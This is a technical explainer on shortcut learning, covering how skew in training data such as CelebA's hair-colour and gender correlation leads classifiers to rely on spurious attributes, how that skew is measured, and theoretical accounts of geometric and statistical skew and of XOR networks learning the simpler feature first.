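# How skewed training data makes classifiers rely on shortcut attributes, and whether the skew can be detected

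## What a shortcut attribute is and how skew is measured

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "blond" and "not blond". Developers rarely write its rules by hand. They collect examples with the right answers attached, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs match the labels. If an incidental property of the examples nearly always accompanies a label, the trained classifier may use that property instead of what the label stands for. Researchers study this problem under several names, including spurious correlation, shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that the communities using these names seldom cite one another.

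The most familiar example is CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no annotations for hair colour, gender and 38 other attributes. According to *ExMap* (2024), its training set contains 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network to predict hair colour from these photographs. It classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly overall, but only 41.1% in the group where it did worst. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) attributes such failures to models using gender as a sign of hair colour, because about 94% of the blond people in CelebA are women. The models therefore do badly on blond men.

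Sagawa and colleagues had trained the network in the usual way, by minimising average error (the technical name is empirical risk minimisation). The procedure looks for the parameters θ that make

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible, where x_i is a photograph, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the network's output and ℓ a penalty that grows as output and label diverge. Gender does not appear in the formula, and neither does any instruction about which part of the picture to use. Nor does an average give much weight to a small group. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men among 19,962 people, so getting 59% of them wrong costs about half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

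In this example, hair colour is the target attribute, which the classifier is meant to predict. Gender is the shortcut attribute, which correlates with the target in the training data but which the classifier should not use. (CelebA's annotation records how a person looks, which need not match how that person identifies.) The core features are the features of the picture that determine the target, here the colour of the hair. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, sort examples by whether a rule based on the shortcut alone would classify them correctly. If the rule is that women are blond and men are dark-haired, blond women and dark-haired men are aligned examples because they fit it, while blond men and dark-haired women are conflicting examples because they don't.

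Which attribute counts as a shortcut depends on what the developer wants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird by its body, but a good feature if the task is to sort birds by habitat. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of correlation, either of which a classifier can learn in training. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds being found near water, and others are created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

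### The skew S and its conversions

The skew, S, is the share of training examples that are aligned. A value of 0.5 means no association between shortcut and label, and 1 means a perfect one. Experimenters who want a dataset with a chosen skew can use a simple sampling rule, which Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, applied to build classifiers with a known bias on which to try out their attribute-discovery method. Let t = 1 stand for blond and t = 0 for not blond, and let b = 0 stand for a woman and b = 1 for a man. Draw the label by a fair coin toss, so that the two labels are balanced, and then draw the gender so that

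P(b = 0 | t = 1) = S

P(b = 0 | t = 0) = 1 − S

Blond women and dark-haired men then each make up S/2 of the data, and blond men and dark-haired women each make up (1 − S)/2. Men and women are equally common overall.

Recoding gender so that a = 1 for a woman makes a agree with t in the aligned examples. The covariance of a and t is then P(a = 1, t = 1) − P(a = 1)P(t = 1) = S/2 − 1/4, and each variable has variance 1/4, so the correlation coefficient is 2S − 1. The original coding gives a correlation of the same size but with a negative sign, because b = 0 accompanies t = 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses the same factor in its theory, multiplying the strength of the shortcut feature by 2S − 1 to work out whether training will pick up that feature before the core feature.

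Mutual information measures the same association in bits, as the amount by which knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other. Before anyone looks at the label, gender is a fair coin toss and so carries one bit of uncertainty. Once the label is known, the uncertainty left is

H(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S),

and the mutual information is therefore 1 − H(S) bits.

A classifier that used only the shortcut would be right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) note this for the equivalent rule in their setting in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The classifier's accuracy on data with the same skew is therefore S. A developer who tests on data collected the same way as the training set could see 95% or 99% accuracy and have no reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the shortcut,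 although it would score 50% on a test set with four equal-sized groups.

For a training set of 10,000 photographs the numbers are as follows.

| S | Blond women (aligned) | Dark-haired men (aligned) | Blond men (conflicting) | Dark-haired women (conflicting) | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3,750 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
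| 0.90 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The scales give different impressions of the same data. Between S = 0.95 and S = 0.99, the correlation rises only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the number of conflicting photographs falls from 500 to 100. The labels "blond" and "woman" differ only in those photographs, so training has no other examples that distinguish the two, and an auditor who holds the data has no others for catching a classifier that confuses them. The conflicting photographs also have little influence on training, because the average loss equals S times the loss on aligned examples plus (1 − S) times the loss on conflicting ones. At S = 0.99, the conflicting examples get one hundredth of the weight.

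At S = 1 there are no conflicting examples, and researchers disagree about whether the term "spurious" still applies. The definition in Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, requires the attribute to occur with more than one label, which excludes a perfect association. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not affect whether it is spurious. Their view seems more useful for auditing, because when the association is perfect, the training data cannot help distinguish the two attributes.

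Some papers report skew as the aligned share and others as the conflicting share, so readers comparing papers need to check which is used. An aligned share of 99.5% and a conflicting share of 0.5% are the same skew. Nam and colleagues give the aligned share, with values from 95% to 99.5%. LaBonte and Muthukumar use a parameter λ for the conflicting share, 1 − S, so a lower λ means a stronger correlation. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) also uses the conflicting share, describing datasets with a "bias-conflict ratio" of 0.5% or 1.0%. The conversions above assume two labels and two values of the shortcut. Nam and colleagues' coloured digits come in ten classes, each with its usual colour, so an aligned share of 10%, rather than 50%, would mean no association.

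Real data are seldom this symmetrical. In CelebA, nearly all of the skew is among blond people, 94% of whom are women. The people who are not blond divide almost evenly, with 48% men. Blond people are also only 15% of the training set. The group counts give a correlation of 0.31 and mutual information of about 0.08 bits, well below the row for S = 0.75. Only 24% of the women are blond, so gender alone would not justify predicting "blond" for a woman. Still, a woman in CelebA is about twelve times as likely as a man to be blond, and a classifier can use that ratio when the hair color is unclear.

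For this reason experimenters often resample CelebA to get a cleaner skew. *HSFM* (2026) uses 5,000 photographs from each aligned group and 100 from each conflicting group, so S is about 0.98. Delzer and Bender built two versions with balanced labels. In the symmetric version, the four groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data, so S is again 0.98, and the correlation is 0.96. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the blond people are still women, but the non-blond people are half men and half women, and the correlation drops to 0.55. Measuring the skew therefore requires knowing the gender split among non-blond people as well as blond people.

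### Skew and under-representation

A group can also be rare without any link between attribute and label. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs contains 9,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each are blond. The four groups then number 4,500, 4,500, 500 and 500, the same sizes as in the row for S = 0.9. But the two small groups are now blond men and dark-haired men, so the correlation between gender and hair colour is zero, and a classifier gains nothing by using gender as a cue. It may well still do worse on men, because it has fewer examples of them.

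Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define this distinction formally. A spurious correlation exists when, among inputs with the same core features, an attribute is much more common with a given label than it is overall. Attribute imbalance exists when one value of the attribute is much rarer than another. They treat imbalance between labels as a separate category, and classify CelebA as having both a spurious correlation and label imbalance. When they rebalanced the training of only a network's final stage, which turns internal features into a decision, worst-group accuracy rose clearly on datasets dominated by spurious correlation but did not improve on those dominated by attribute imbalance. Someone who finds a poorly served group and assumes a shortcut is the cause may therefore choose a remedy that does not work.

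### What "detecting the skew" can mean

The simplest way to measure skew in the data is to count the examples in each of the four groups. This requires access to the training set and an annotation of the shortcut attribute for each example. At high skew, the annotations must also be accurate. With S = 0.99 in the table above, there are 50 blond men and 4,950 blond women. If annotators mark 1% of the women as men by mistake, the apparent number of blond men roughly doubles. Delzer and Bender point out that CelebA's annotations are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong.

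A model can encode an attribute without using it to reach its answer. A neural network turns an image into long lists of numbers, its internal activations, before it gives an answer. To test whether the activations encode gender, an auditor trains a probe, a simple second classifier, to predict gender from them. Delzer and Bender describe a method that then tests whether the network's answer depends on this information. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the auditor calculates how much the network's output changes along that direction. Another method they review, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of examples. This can make the answer depend less on gender without changing the activations that feed the last layer or what they encode about gender.

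Reliance is the degree to which the output changes when only the shortcut attribute changes. The counterfactual test measures it directly: take an image, change the one attribute, keep everything else the same, and compare the two outputs. In Li and Xu's notation a classifier that does not rely on b satisfies

P(t̂ | I(b = b₁)) = P(t̂ | I(b = b₂)),

where I(b = b₁) and I(b = b₂) are the two versions of the image and t̂ is the predicted target. The average gap between the two sides, over many images, is a measure of reliance. It can register a shift in the predicted probability from 1.00 to 0.90, which leaves the classifier's final answer unchanged. For hair colour, *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) applies generated counterfactual images to 1,024 test photographs and reports a negative relationship between "blond" and "male" in an ordinarily trained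 model. Training aimed at the worst group removed it and left a slightly positive one.

It is difficult to change a person's gender in an image while keeping everything else the same. No one can photograph the same person as a man and as a woman, so a generative model has to produce the second image, and a model trained on celebrity photographs may lighten the hair when it changes the face. Gender also involves several visible features, including beard, make-up, hairstyle and chin shape, and it is not obvious which of them a fair test should change.

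Worst-group accuracy, which can be measured without edited images, is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining target and shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, found a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. This is indirect evidence of reliance, since a classifier may also do badly on a group because the group is small, hard to classify or poorly labelled. The accuracy must also be measured on new examples, because the same network correctly classified at least 99.9% of every group in its training photographs. Small groups also make the figure imprecise. Delzer and Bender's two CelebA classifiers reached 38.2% and 40.6%, but their smallest test group held 165 people, so the difference amounts to four photographs.

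A classifier trained on skewed data does not always rely on the shortcut attribute. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, with the colour matching the digit in 99% of the examples. When the network had to name the digit and colour was the shortcut, accuracy on a balanced test set was 50.3%, against 96.4% after training on unskewed data. When the network had to name the colour and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy stayed at 99.97%.

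The most ambitious kind of detection is inferring the composition of the training data from the finished model. An auditor without access to the photographs might want to know whether women made up half of the blond people in them or nearly all. The model's reliance on gender would be a clue, but an auditor who found no reliance could not conclude that the data were balanced. Nam and colleagues trained two networks on equally skewed data, and only one of them relied on the shortcut.

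## Theory of how linear classifiers absorb a correlated attribute

### When the core feature is noisy

The simplest explanation for reliance is that the shortcut adds information which the core feature lacks. Suppose poor lighting makes hair colour hard to read in many photographs. Let y = +1 stand for blond and y = −1 for not blond, with the two equally common. Let x_c, the hair colour as it appears in the photograph, follow a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ². Let the shortcut a be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let it equal y with probability S. If x_c and a are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that the person is blond as

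2x_c/σ² + a ln(S/(1 − S)).

Predicting "blond" whenever this sum is positive gives the lowest average error of any classifier. At any S above 0.5 this rule uses gender, so a training procedure that minimises average error is working as intended when it arrives at the rule. With σ = 1 and S = 0.9, the best rule is to call a woman blond if x_c exceeds −1.10 and a man blond if x_c exceeds +1.10. It misclassifies 7% of photographs, against 16% for a rule that uses hair colour alone, but it is wrong on 54% of conflicting examples. The best rule for S = 0.99 is wrong on 90% of them.

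Noise can also make a model rely on a shortcut, through memorisation. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analyse a linear model with so many irrelevant inputs that it can memorise any training example by its random peculiarities. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example in which noise has hidden the label, a constant fraction of the training set. Memorising requires large weights, and gradient training tends towards small ones, so it favours the shortcut when conflicting examples are rare. For skews of at least 0.9995 and a sufficiently noisy core feature, they prove that the large model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. In simulations with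 3,000 examples, making the model larger no longer increased the worst group's error once the four groups were equal in size.

### The puzzle of a fully predictive core feature

As σ² approaches zero, the first term in the log-odds outweighs the second and the best classifier ignores gender. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts CelebA among the tasks of this kind, because the hair colour in the image determines the label. Classifiers trained on CelebA still rely on gender.

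Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reproduced the problem with a linear classifier. They trained it to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images from the standard MNIST collection. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear rule to separate the two classes perfectly, and added a shortcut feature of +100 or −100. At test time they reversed the shortcut's association with the label. Accuracy fell progressively as the training skew rose from 0.5 to 1.

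Their theory covers what they call easy-to-learn tasks, which they define so as to rule out simpler explanations. The core features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and in use. The shortcut takes only two values, −B and +B, and has its own coordinate in the input. Among examples with the same label, it is independent of the core features. A linear classifier for such a task computes a score

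f(x) = w_c·x_c + w_s x_s + b

and predicts the label by the sign of the score. Here x_s is the shortcut, w_s its weight, x_c the core features and w_c their weights. The margin of an example is y f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right.

If one linear rule fits all the training data, many others do too, and the training procedure determines which one is learned. With the usual logistic loss, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction slowly approaches that of the max-margin classifier. Among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the max-margin classifier has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

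In the simplest easy-to-learn task, this classifier does not use the shortcut. The task has one core feature, equal to y, so the data consist of four points. An aligned example has margin w_c + Bw_s and a conflicting example has margin w_c − Bw_s. Both margins must be at least 1, so w_c must be at least 1 + B|w_s|, and the smallest norm comes from w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The skew does not enter the calculation, so the answer is the same at S = 0.5 and S = 0.99. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the different behavior of real classifiers to two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

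### Geometric skew

The four-point example leaves out variation in the core feature. Suppose some blond people have unmistakably blond hair and others are borderline. A large group will usually contain more borderline cases than a small one, so the aligned examples will come closer to the boundary between the classes. Suppose the nearest aligned examples have x_c = ±1, the nearest conflicting examples have x_c = ±2, and B = 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs w_c = 1 to give every example a margin of at least 1. But w_c = 2/3 with w_s = 1/3 also achieves this (2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for the nearest aligned examples and 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 for the nearest conflicting ones). Its norm is 0.75 instead of 1, and it is the max-margin classifier. It fits the training data perfectly, but it will misclassify a new blond man whose x_c is below 0.5.

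The general argument compares N_all, the smallest weight norm with which the core features alone give every training example a margin of 1, with N_conf, the smallest norm that does so for the conflicting examples only. Since the conflicting examples are part of the training set, N_all cannot be less than N_conf, but how much larger it is depends on the data. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required norm kept rising as they added training images from MNIST and from two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They take this rise as given, and suspect that it happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases.

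*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains geometric skew using the statistics of extremes. The most extreme of n draws from a normal distribution tends to lie further from the mean as n grows. In a set of 10,000 examples with S = 0.99, each label has 50 examples in the conflicting group and 4,950 in the aligned group. The most extreme draw typically lies about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean in the smaller group and about 3.6 in the larger. The larger group therefore reaches further towards the boundary and tilts the max-margin classifier. If the features follow a uniform distribution, which has no tails, both groups reach almost the same limit and the tilt disappears, so geometric skew depends on the shape of the data as well as on S.

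When N_conf is much smaller than N_all, a classifier that uses the shortcut can reach the required margin with a smaller norm. Suppose B = 1. A shortcut weight of 1 gives every aligned example the required margin of 1. It also subtracts 1 from the margin of every conflicting example, so the core features must supply a margin of 2 on those examples, which takes core weights of norm 2N_conf. The whole classifier then has a norm of about √(1 + 4N_conf²), provided that its core weights do not reduce the margins of aligned examples.

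This leads to a lower bound on the shortcut weight. If w_s is less than 1, the core features must still give the aligned examples a margin of at least 1 − w_s, which takes a norm of roughly (1 − w_s)N_all. The max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than the alternative just described, so w_s cannot be too small. For an upper bound, the core features must give conflicting examples a margin of 1 + w_s, at a norm of at least (1 + w_s)N_conf, and the total cannot exceed N_all. Writing κ for N_conf/N_all, Nagarajan and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 1:

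1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1.

This informal version leaves out some conditions. The proof supports a stronger lower bound of about 1 − 2κ when N_all is large. At κ = 0.1, the published lower bound on w_s is 0.37, and the stronger one is 0.8.

As the conflicting group shrinks to nothing, κ goes to 0, the upper bound goes to infinity, and the lower bound on the shortcut weight rises to 1. At that weight, reversing the shortcut changes the score by 2, which turns a margin of 1 into −1 and makes a correct answer wrong. As S approaches 0.5, N_conf approaches N_all and the upper bound forces the shortcut weight towards 0. Between these extremes, the bounds are loose. In the example with nearest points at 1 and 2, κ is 0.5 and the theorem allows any weight from −0.41 to 1, while the actual weight is 1/3.

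Nagarajan and colleagues found the same effect outside image recognition. They trained a linear classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity using 20 facts about people's bodies and habits, with use of public transport as the shortcut. In the original data, public transport use had almost no association with the label, and the classifier got every test example right. They then trained on a selected sample of 581 aligned and 10 conflicting examples. The resulting classifier was 99.5% accurate on aligned test examples and 57.2% accurate on conflicting ones.

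*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an even smaller example of how a shortcut reduces the norm of a model's weights, using a model that predicts a number. Without the shortcut, the model fits its single training example with a weight of 2 on one core feature. With the shortcut, it fits the example equally well with two weights of 1, which lowers the norm from 2 to 1.41.

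The effect can also occur when a model has fewer parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples at S = 0.9. One input equalled the label exactly, another was the shortcut multiplied by 10, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but only about 90% of new aligned examples and 30% of new conflicting ones. Because of the shortcut's large scale, a weight of 0.1 on it was enough to give aligned examples a margin of 1. The model fitted the hundred or so conflicting training examples largely through their noise, which new examples do not share. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier weights the shortcut more than the perfect core feature when the conflicting group is small enough, the shortcut's scale is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. They also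 prove that a classifier with fewer inputs than training examples, and exactly the same margin on every training example, would use only the core feature. They therefore attribute the reliance on shortcuts to the max-margin preference. In their tests on image and language tasks, loss functions that push margins towards equality reduced this reliance.

A geometric skew can arise even when the attribute has no association with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted about 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the animal, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish. A neural network trained on them lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test photograph was greenish. They attribute the loss to the difference between the two colour channels, which is a copy of the picture, positive in bluish photographs and negative in greenish ones. A classifier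 can use this copy to recognise the animal in almost all of the training set, but it then makes errors on greenish photographs, where the copy is reversed. Counting tints against labels would not reveal the problem, because it would give a skew of 0.5, which indicates no association.

### Statistical skew

The max-margin classifier describes the end of training, and real training stops earlier. Even where there is no geometric skew, the skew in the data affects the weights along the way. At the start all weights are zero and every example has the same influence on the first update. The update to the shortcut weight is then proportional to the average of y x_s, which is

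SB − (1 − S)B = (2S − 1)B.

The aligned and conflicting examples cancel out at S = 0.5. In the four-point example with B = 1, the first step at S = 0.9 gives the shortcut 80% as much weight as the core feature.

The rest of training can be solved exactly for that example if the loss is exp(−y f(x)), which behaves much like the logistic loss, and the steps are infinitely small. The average loss is

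L = S e^−(w_c + w_s) + (1 − S) e^−(w_c − w_s).

Let u = w_c + w_s be the margin of the aligned examples and v = w_c − w_s the margin of the conflicting ones. Moving down the gradient of L changes them at the rates

du/dt = 2S e^−u and dv/dt = 2(1 − S) e^−v.

Both weights start at zero, so integrating gives u = ln(1 + 2St) and v = ln(1 + 2(1 − S)t). Half the sum and half the difference of these are the two weights:

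w_c = ½ ln(1 + 2St) + ½ ln(1 + 2(1 − S)t)

w_s = ½ ln[(1 + 2St)/(1 + 2(1 − S)t)].

The core weight w_c grows like ln t throughout training. The shortcut weight w_s rises towards a limit of ½ ln(S/(1 − S)) and never falls. This limit is the weight that would minimise the loss if the classifier used only the shortcut. The core weight multiplies the loss on both groups by the same factor, e^−w_c, so it slows the growth of w_s without changing its limit. The classifier's relative use of the shortcut falls only because w_c keeps growing, and that growth becomes very slow as the loss and its gradient shrink.

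| S | Ceiling of the shortcut weight | w_s/w_c at t = 100 | w_s/w_c at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.001, t = 1,000,000 corresponds to a billion steps. For S = 0.9, the weights at t = 1,000,000 are 1.10 and 13.30. Halving their ratio would take about 600,000 times as much training.

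Nagarajan and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends this to any easy-to-learn task in which the core features have the same distribution in the aligned and conflicting groups. For large t, the contribution of the shortcut to the score, divided by that of the core features, satisfies

w_s B/|w_c·x_c| ≤ O( ln(S/(1 − S)) / ln t ).

The O omits constant factors, so the theorem shows how the ratio changes with S and t but not its size in a particular case. A matching lower bound shrinks like 1/ln t and is positive whenever S exceeds 0.5. Some reliance therefore remains at any finite time, and it fades more slowly at higher skew. At S = 1, the four-point solution has w_s = w_c throughout, and a conflicting example has a score of 0.

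At any S below 1, the classifier in the four-point example gets all four points right because w_c is always larger than w_s. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 100%, and an auditor who looked only at errors would miss the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. Reversing the shortcut would reveal this reliance, because the score would change by 2w_s. The reliance can still cause errors if the shortcut is stronger in use than in training. At S = 0.99 and t = 100, doubling the shortcut's size would make the classifier wrong on every conflicting example.

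With a larger B, training can at first make the classifier worse on conflicting examples. Their margin initially changes at the rate 1 − (2S − 1)B², which is negative at S = 0.9 if B is above about 1.12. The same can happen in the neural network that Fazla and Hashemi analyse. If the shortcut's strength multiplied by 2S − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength, the expected loss on conflicting examples rises as soon as training begins, while the loss on aligned examples falls.

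### Separating the two mechanisms by copying examples

Skewed data normally contain both geometric and statistical skew, because a small conflicting group has few distinct examples and little weight in the average loss. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by copying examples. An exact copy adds no new condition on the margin, so it leaves the max-margin classifier and the geometric skew unchanged, but it creates statistical skew by adding to the average loss.

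For the MNIST version, the researchers took 30,000 images and made two versions of each, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. The shortcut was an extra image channel with its pixels all off or all on. These 60,000 examples formed the control set, which had no skew of either kind. The researchers then added copies of the aligned examples until aligned examples outnumbered conflicting ones by 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. Networks trained on this larger set lost more accuracy than those trained on the control set when the shortcut's brightness or its association with the label changed. The copies added no new images, so the change in proportions is the likely cause.

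For CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues used coloured lines as the shortcut, with ten configurations, one matching each class. They gave each of 5,000 images all ten configurations, which made a control set of 50,000, and then added 405,000 copies of examples whose lines matched their class. These counts give a ratio of matching to non-matching examples of about 9 to 1, slightly below the 10 to 1 that the paper reports. Training on the set with copies again produced a less robust network than training on the control set, which supports statistical skew as one cause of networks' reliance on the shortcut. But the network trained on the control set was not fully robust either, although its data had neither skew, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect additional causes in the way neural networks learn features.

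The distinction also matters for remedies. Giving conflicting examples more weight in the loss, or copying them, can remove statistical skew but does not change the max-margin classifier, as Sagawa and colleagues point out for large models that fit all their training data. When they trained networks on CelebA with such weights, worst-group error was 25.6% in the smallest network and above 60% in the largest ones. When they instead discarded photographs until the groups were equal in size, which left 3.4% of the data, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. This result fits the theory, because discarding aligned examples reduces both skews, but hair colour in real photographs may also be noisy enough for Sagawa and colleagues' own explanation to apply.

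### What the assumptions exclude

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that, for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on easy-to-learn tasks, the two skews probably cover all the ways a classifier comes to rely on the shortcut. Hair colour and gender do not meet all the conditions for such a task, and each unmet condition creates another way for the classifier to become reliant on the shortcut. Gender shows in several features, including hairstyle, rather than in one two-valued coordinate. Annotators may also disagree about borderline hair colours, so hair colour may not fully predict the label.

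Many weak cues can together form a strong shortcut. In one MNIST experiment, each pixel of an added channel agreed with the label 55% or 60% of the time, independently of the others. At 55%, a majority vote over 784 such pixels would be right more than 99% of the time. Completely reversing the association at test time reduced the network's accuracy to 0. An auditor who measured each pixel separately would find none that agreed with the label more than 60% of the time.

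The results also depend on the loss. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression, in which the model must match the target value and gains nothing by exceeding it. They measure reliance by combining the shortcut of one example with the core feature of an unrelated one, such as a boat's blue background with a truck, and calculating how the output covaries with the original label. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, reliance is zero on average. A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared norm to the loss, creates reliance. For a target equal to the core feature, with both features taking the values ±1 and unlimited data, the shortcut weight is

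w_s = λ(2S − 1)/((1 + λ)² − (2S − 1)²).

At S = 0.9, reliance on the correlated attribute is 0 without a penalty, 0.14 at λ = 0.1 and 0.25 at λ = 0.6. It falls to 0.07 at λ = 10 because a heavy penalty shrinks all the weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under conditions that include having many more examples than inputs, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising with λ. A developer who tunes λ on data with the same skew would therefore get a classifier that relies on the attribute to some extent. Nagarajan and colleagues, by contrast, suggest a similar penalty as a remedy for statistical skew, because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier. Whether such a penalty helps depends on the loss and on what the model would have learned without it.

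Unlike both linear models, neural networks also learn their features. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 boats and trucks, and found that they relied substantially on the correlated attribute even with almost no penalty. They attribute this to the size of the model, because they proved that a very wide model with random features behaves like linear regression with a built-in penalty. The premise of geometric skew also has some support in networks. Nagarajan and colleagues found that network weights moved further from their starting values when the training set was larger, though for CIFAR-10 the distance levelled off when the step size shrank during training.

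The linear theory applies most directly to a network's last layer. As *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes, retraining that layer alone is logistic regression on features the network has already learned, so results about max-margin classifiers should carry over. Those results do not determine which features the earlier layers learn. Those layers tend to learn simple features first, which LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for a case where the shortcut depends on one input and the core feature depends on two.

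## Theory of why neural networks learn the simpler attribute first

### One input against two

A linear classifier receives the shortcut and the core feature as inputs, each with its own weight. A neural network has to build many of its features from the raw input, and some are harder to build than others. The standard small example is exclusive or (XOR). Every input is +1 or −1, and the label y is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they are equal, so y = −x₁x₂. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone helps predict the label, because both labels remain equally likely when only one of these inputs is known. A third input, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in a fraction S of the examples.

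A linear classifier can use x₃ but cannot compute XOR. A network with one hidden layer can, because each of its neurons outputs max(0, w·x), where w is the neuron's list of weights, and two such neurons add up to an absolute value. The rule

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

gives the right label every time and takes four neurons, each with weights of equal size on both inputs. The shortcut takes two neurons with a weight on one input.

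Training also finds the shortcut more easily. As in a linear classifier, the first step already pushes towards the shortcut in proportion to 2S − 1. But the product of y and x₁ averages zero, so a neuron is pushed towards x₁ only to the extent that it already has weight on x₂. This push is slight when there are many inputs and the starting weights are small and random.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) extends the comparison to features that are products of several inputs. In its calculation, each additional input in the product divides the initial gradient toward the feature by roughly the square root of the total number of inputs. A shortcut that combines fewer inputs than the core feature therefore starts with a larger gradient unless S is close to 0.5.

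### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a network through training on such data. Their examples have d inputs, of which two determine the label, one is the shortcut and the rest are unrelated coin tosses. The conflicting share is λ = 1 − S. The network has p neurons and computes the score

f(x) = (1/p) Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x),

whose sign is the prediction. Training adjusts both the input weights w_j and the output weights a_j to reduce the logistic loss, and each step uses a fresh batch of examples. The network therefore cannot get by through memorising conflicting examples, as the large linear models could.

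The analysis divides training into three phases. In the first, very short phase, every neuron's weight on the shortcut attribute x₃ comes to have the same sign as its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score whenever it is active, so it helps on most examples if it is active when x₃ = +1, which requires a positive weight on x₃. About half the neurons start with the wrong sign, and training pushes their shortcut weights through zero.

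In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. Each step changes a neuron's shortcut weight in proportion to its output weight times ½ − λ, which equals (2S − 1)/2, and the shortcut and output weights reinforce each other. The XOR weights also grow roughly exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of order √d. After about (log log d)/η steps, where η is the step size, the sign of the output matches x₃ on nearly all inputs.

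In the third phase, which takes up most of the training, the shortcut suppresses the core feature. With the logistic loss, each example influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. The network classifies aligned examples correctly and with growing confidence, so their influence shrinks. Conflicting examples still have nearly the maximum influence, but there are very few of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the main term in the growth of the XOR weights shrinks like e^−γ, where γ is the average margin that the shortcut provides.

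Their Theorem 3.2 gives the outcome. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, and the step size, width, batch size and starting weights meet certain conditions, then after at most about (log d)/η steps the network has, with high probability,

accuracy on aligned examples ≥ 1 − d^−C

accuracy on conflicting examples ≤ d^−C

for a large constant C. As d grows, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. The proof builds on a result by Margalit Glasgow, who showed that a network of this kind learns XOR in about the same number of steps when there is no shortcut. The shortcut is therefore what prevents the network from learning XOR in that time.

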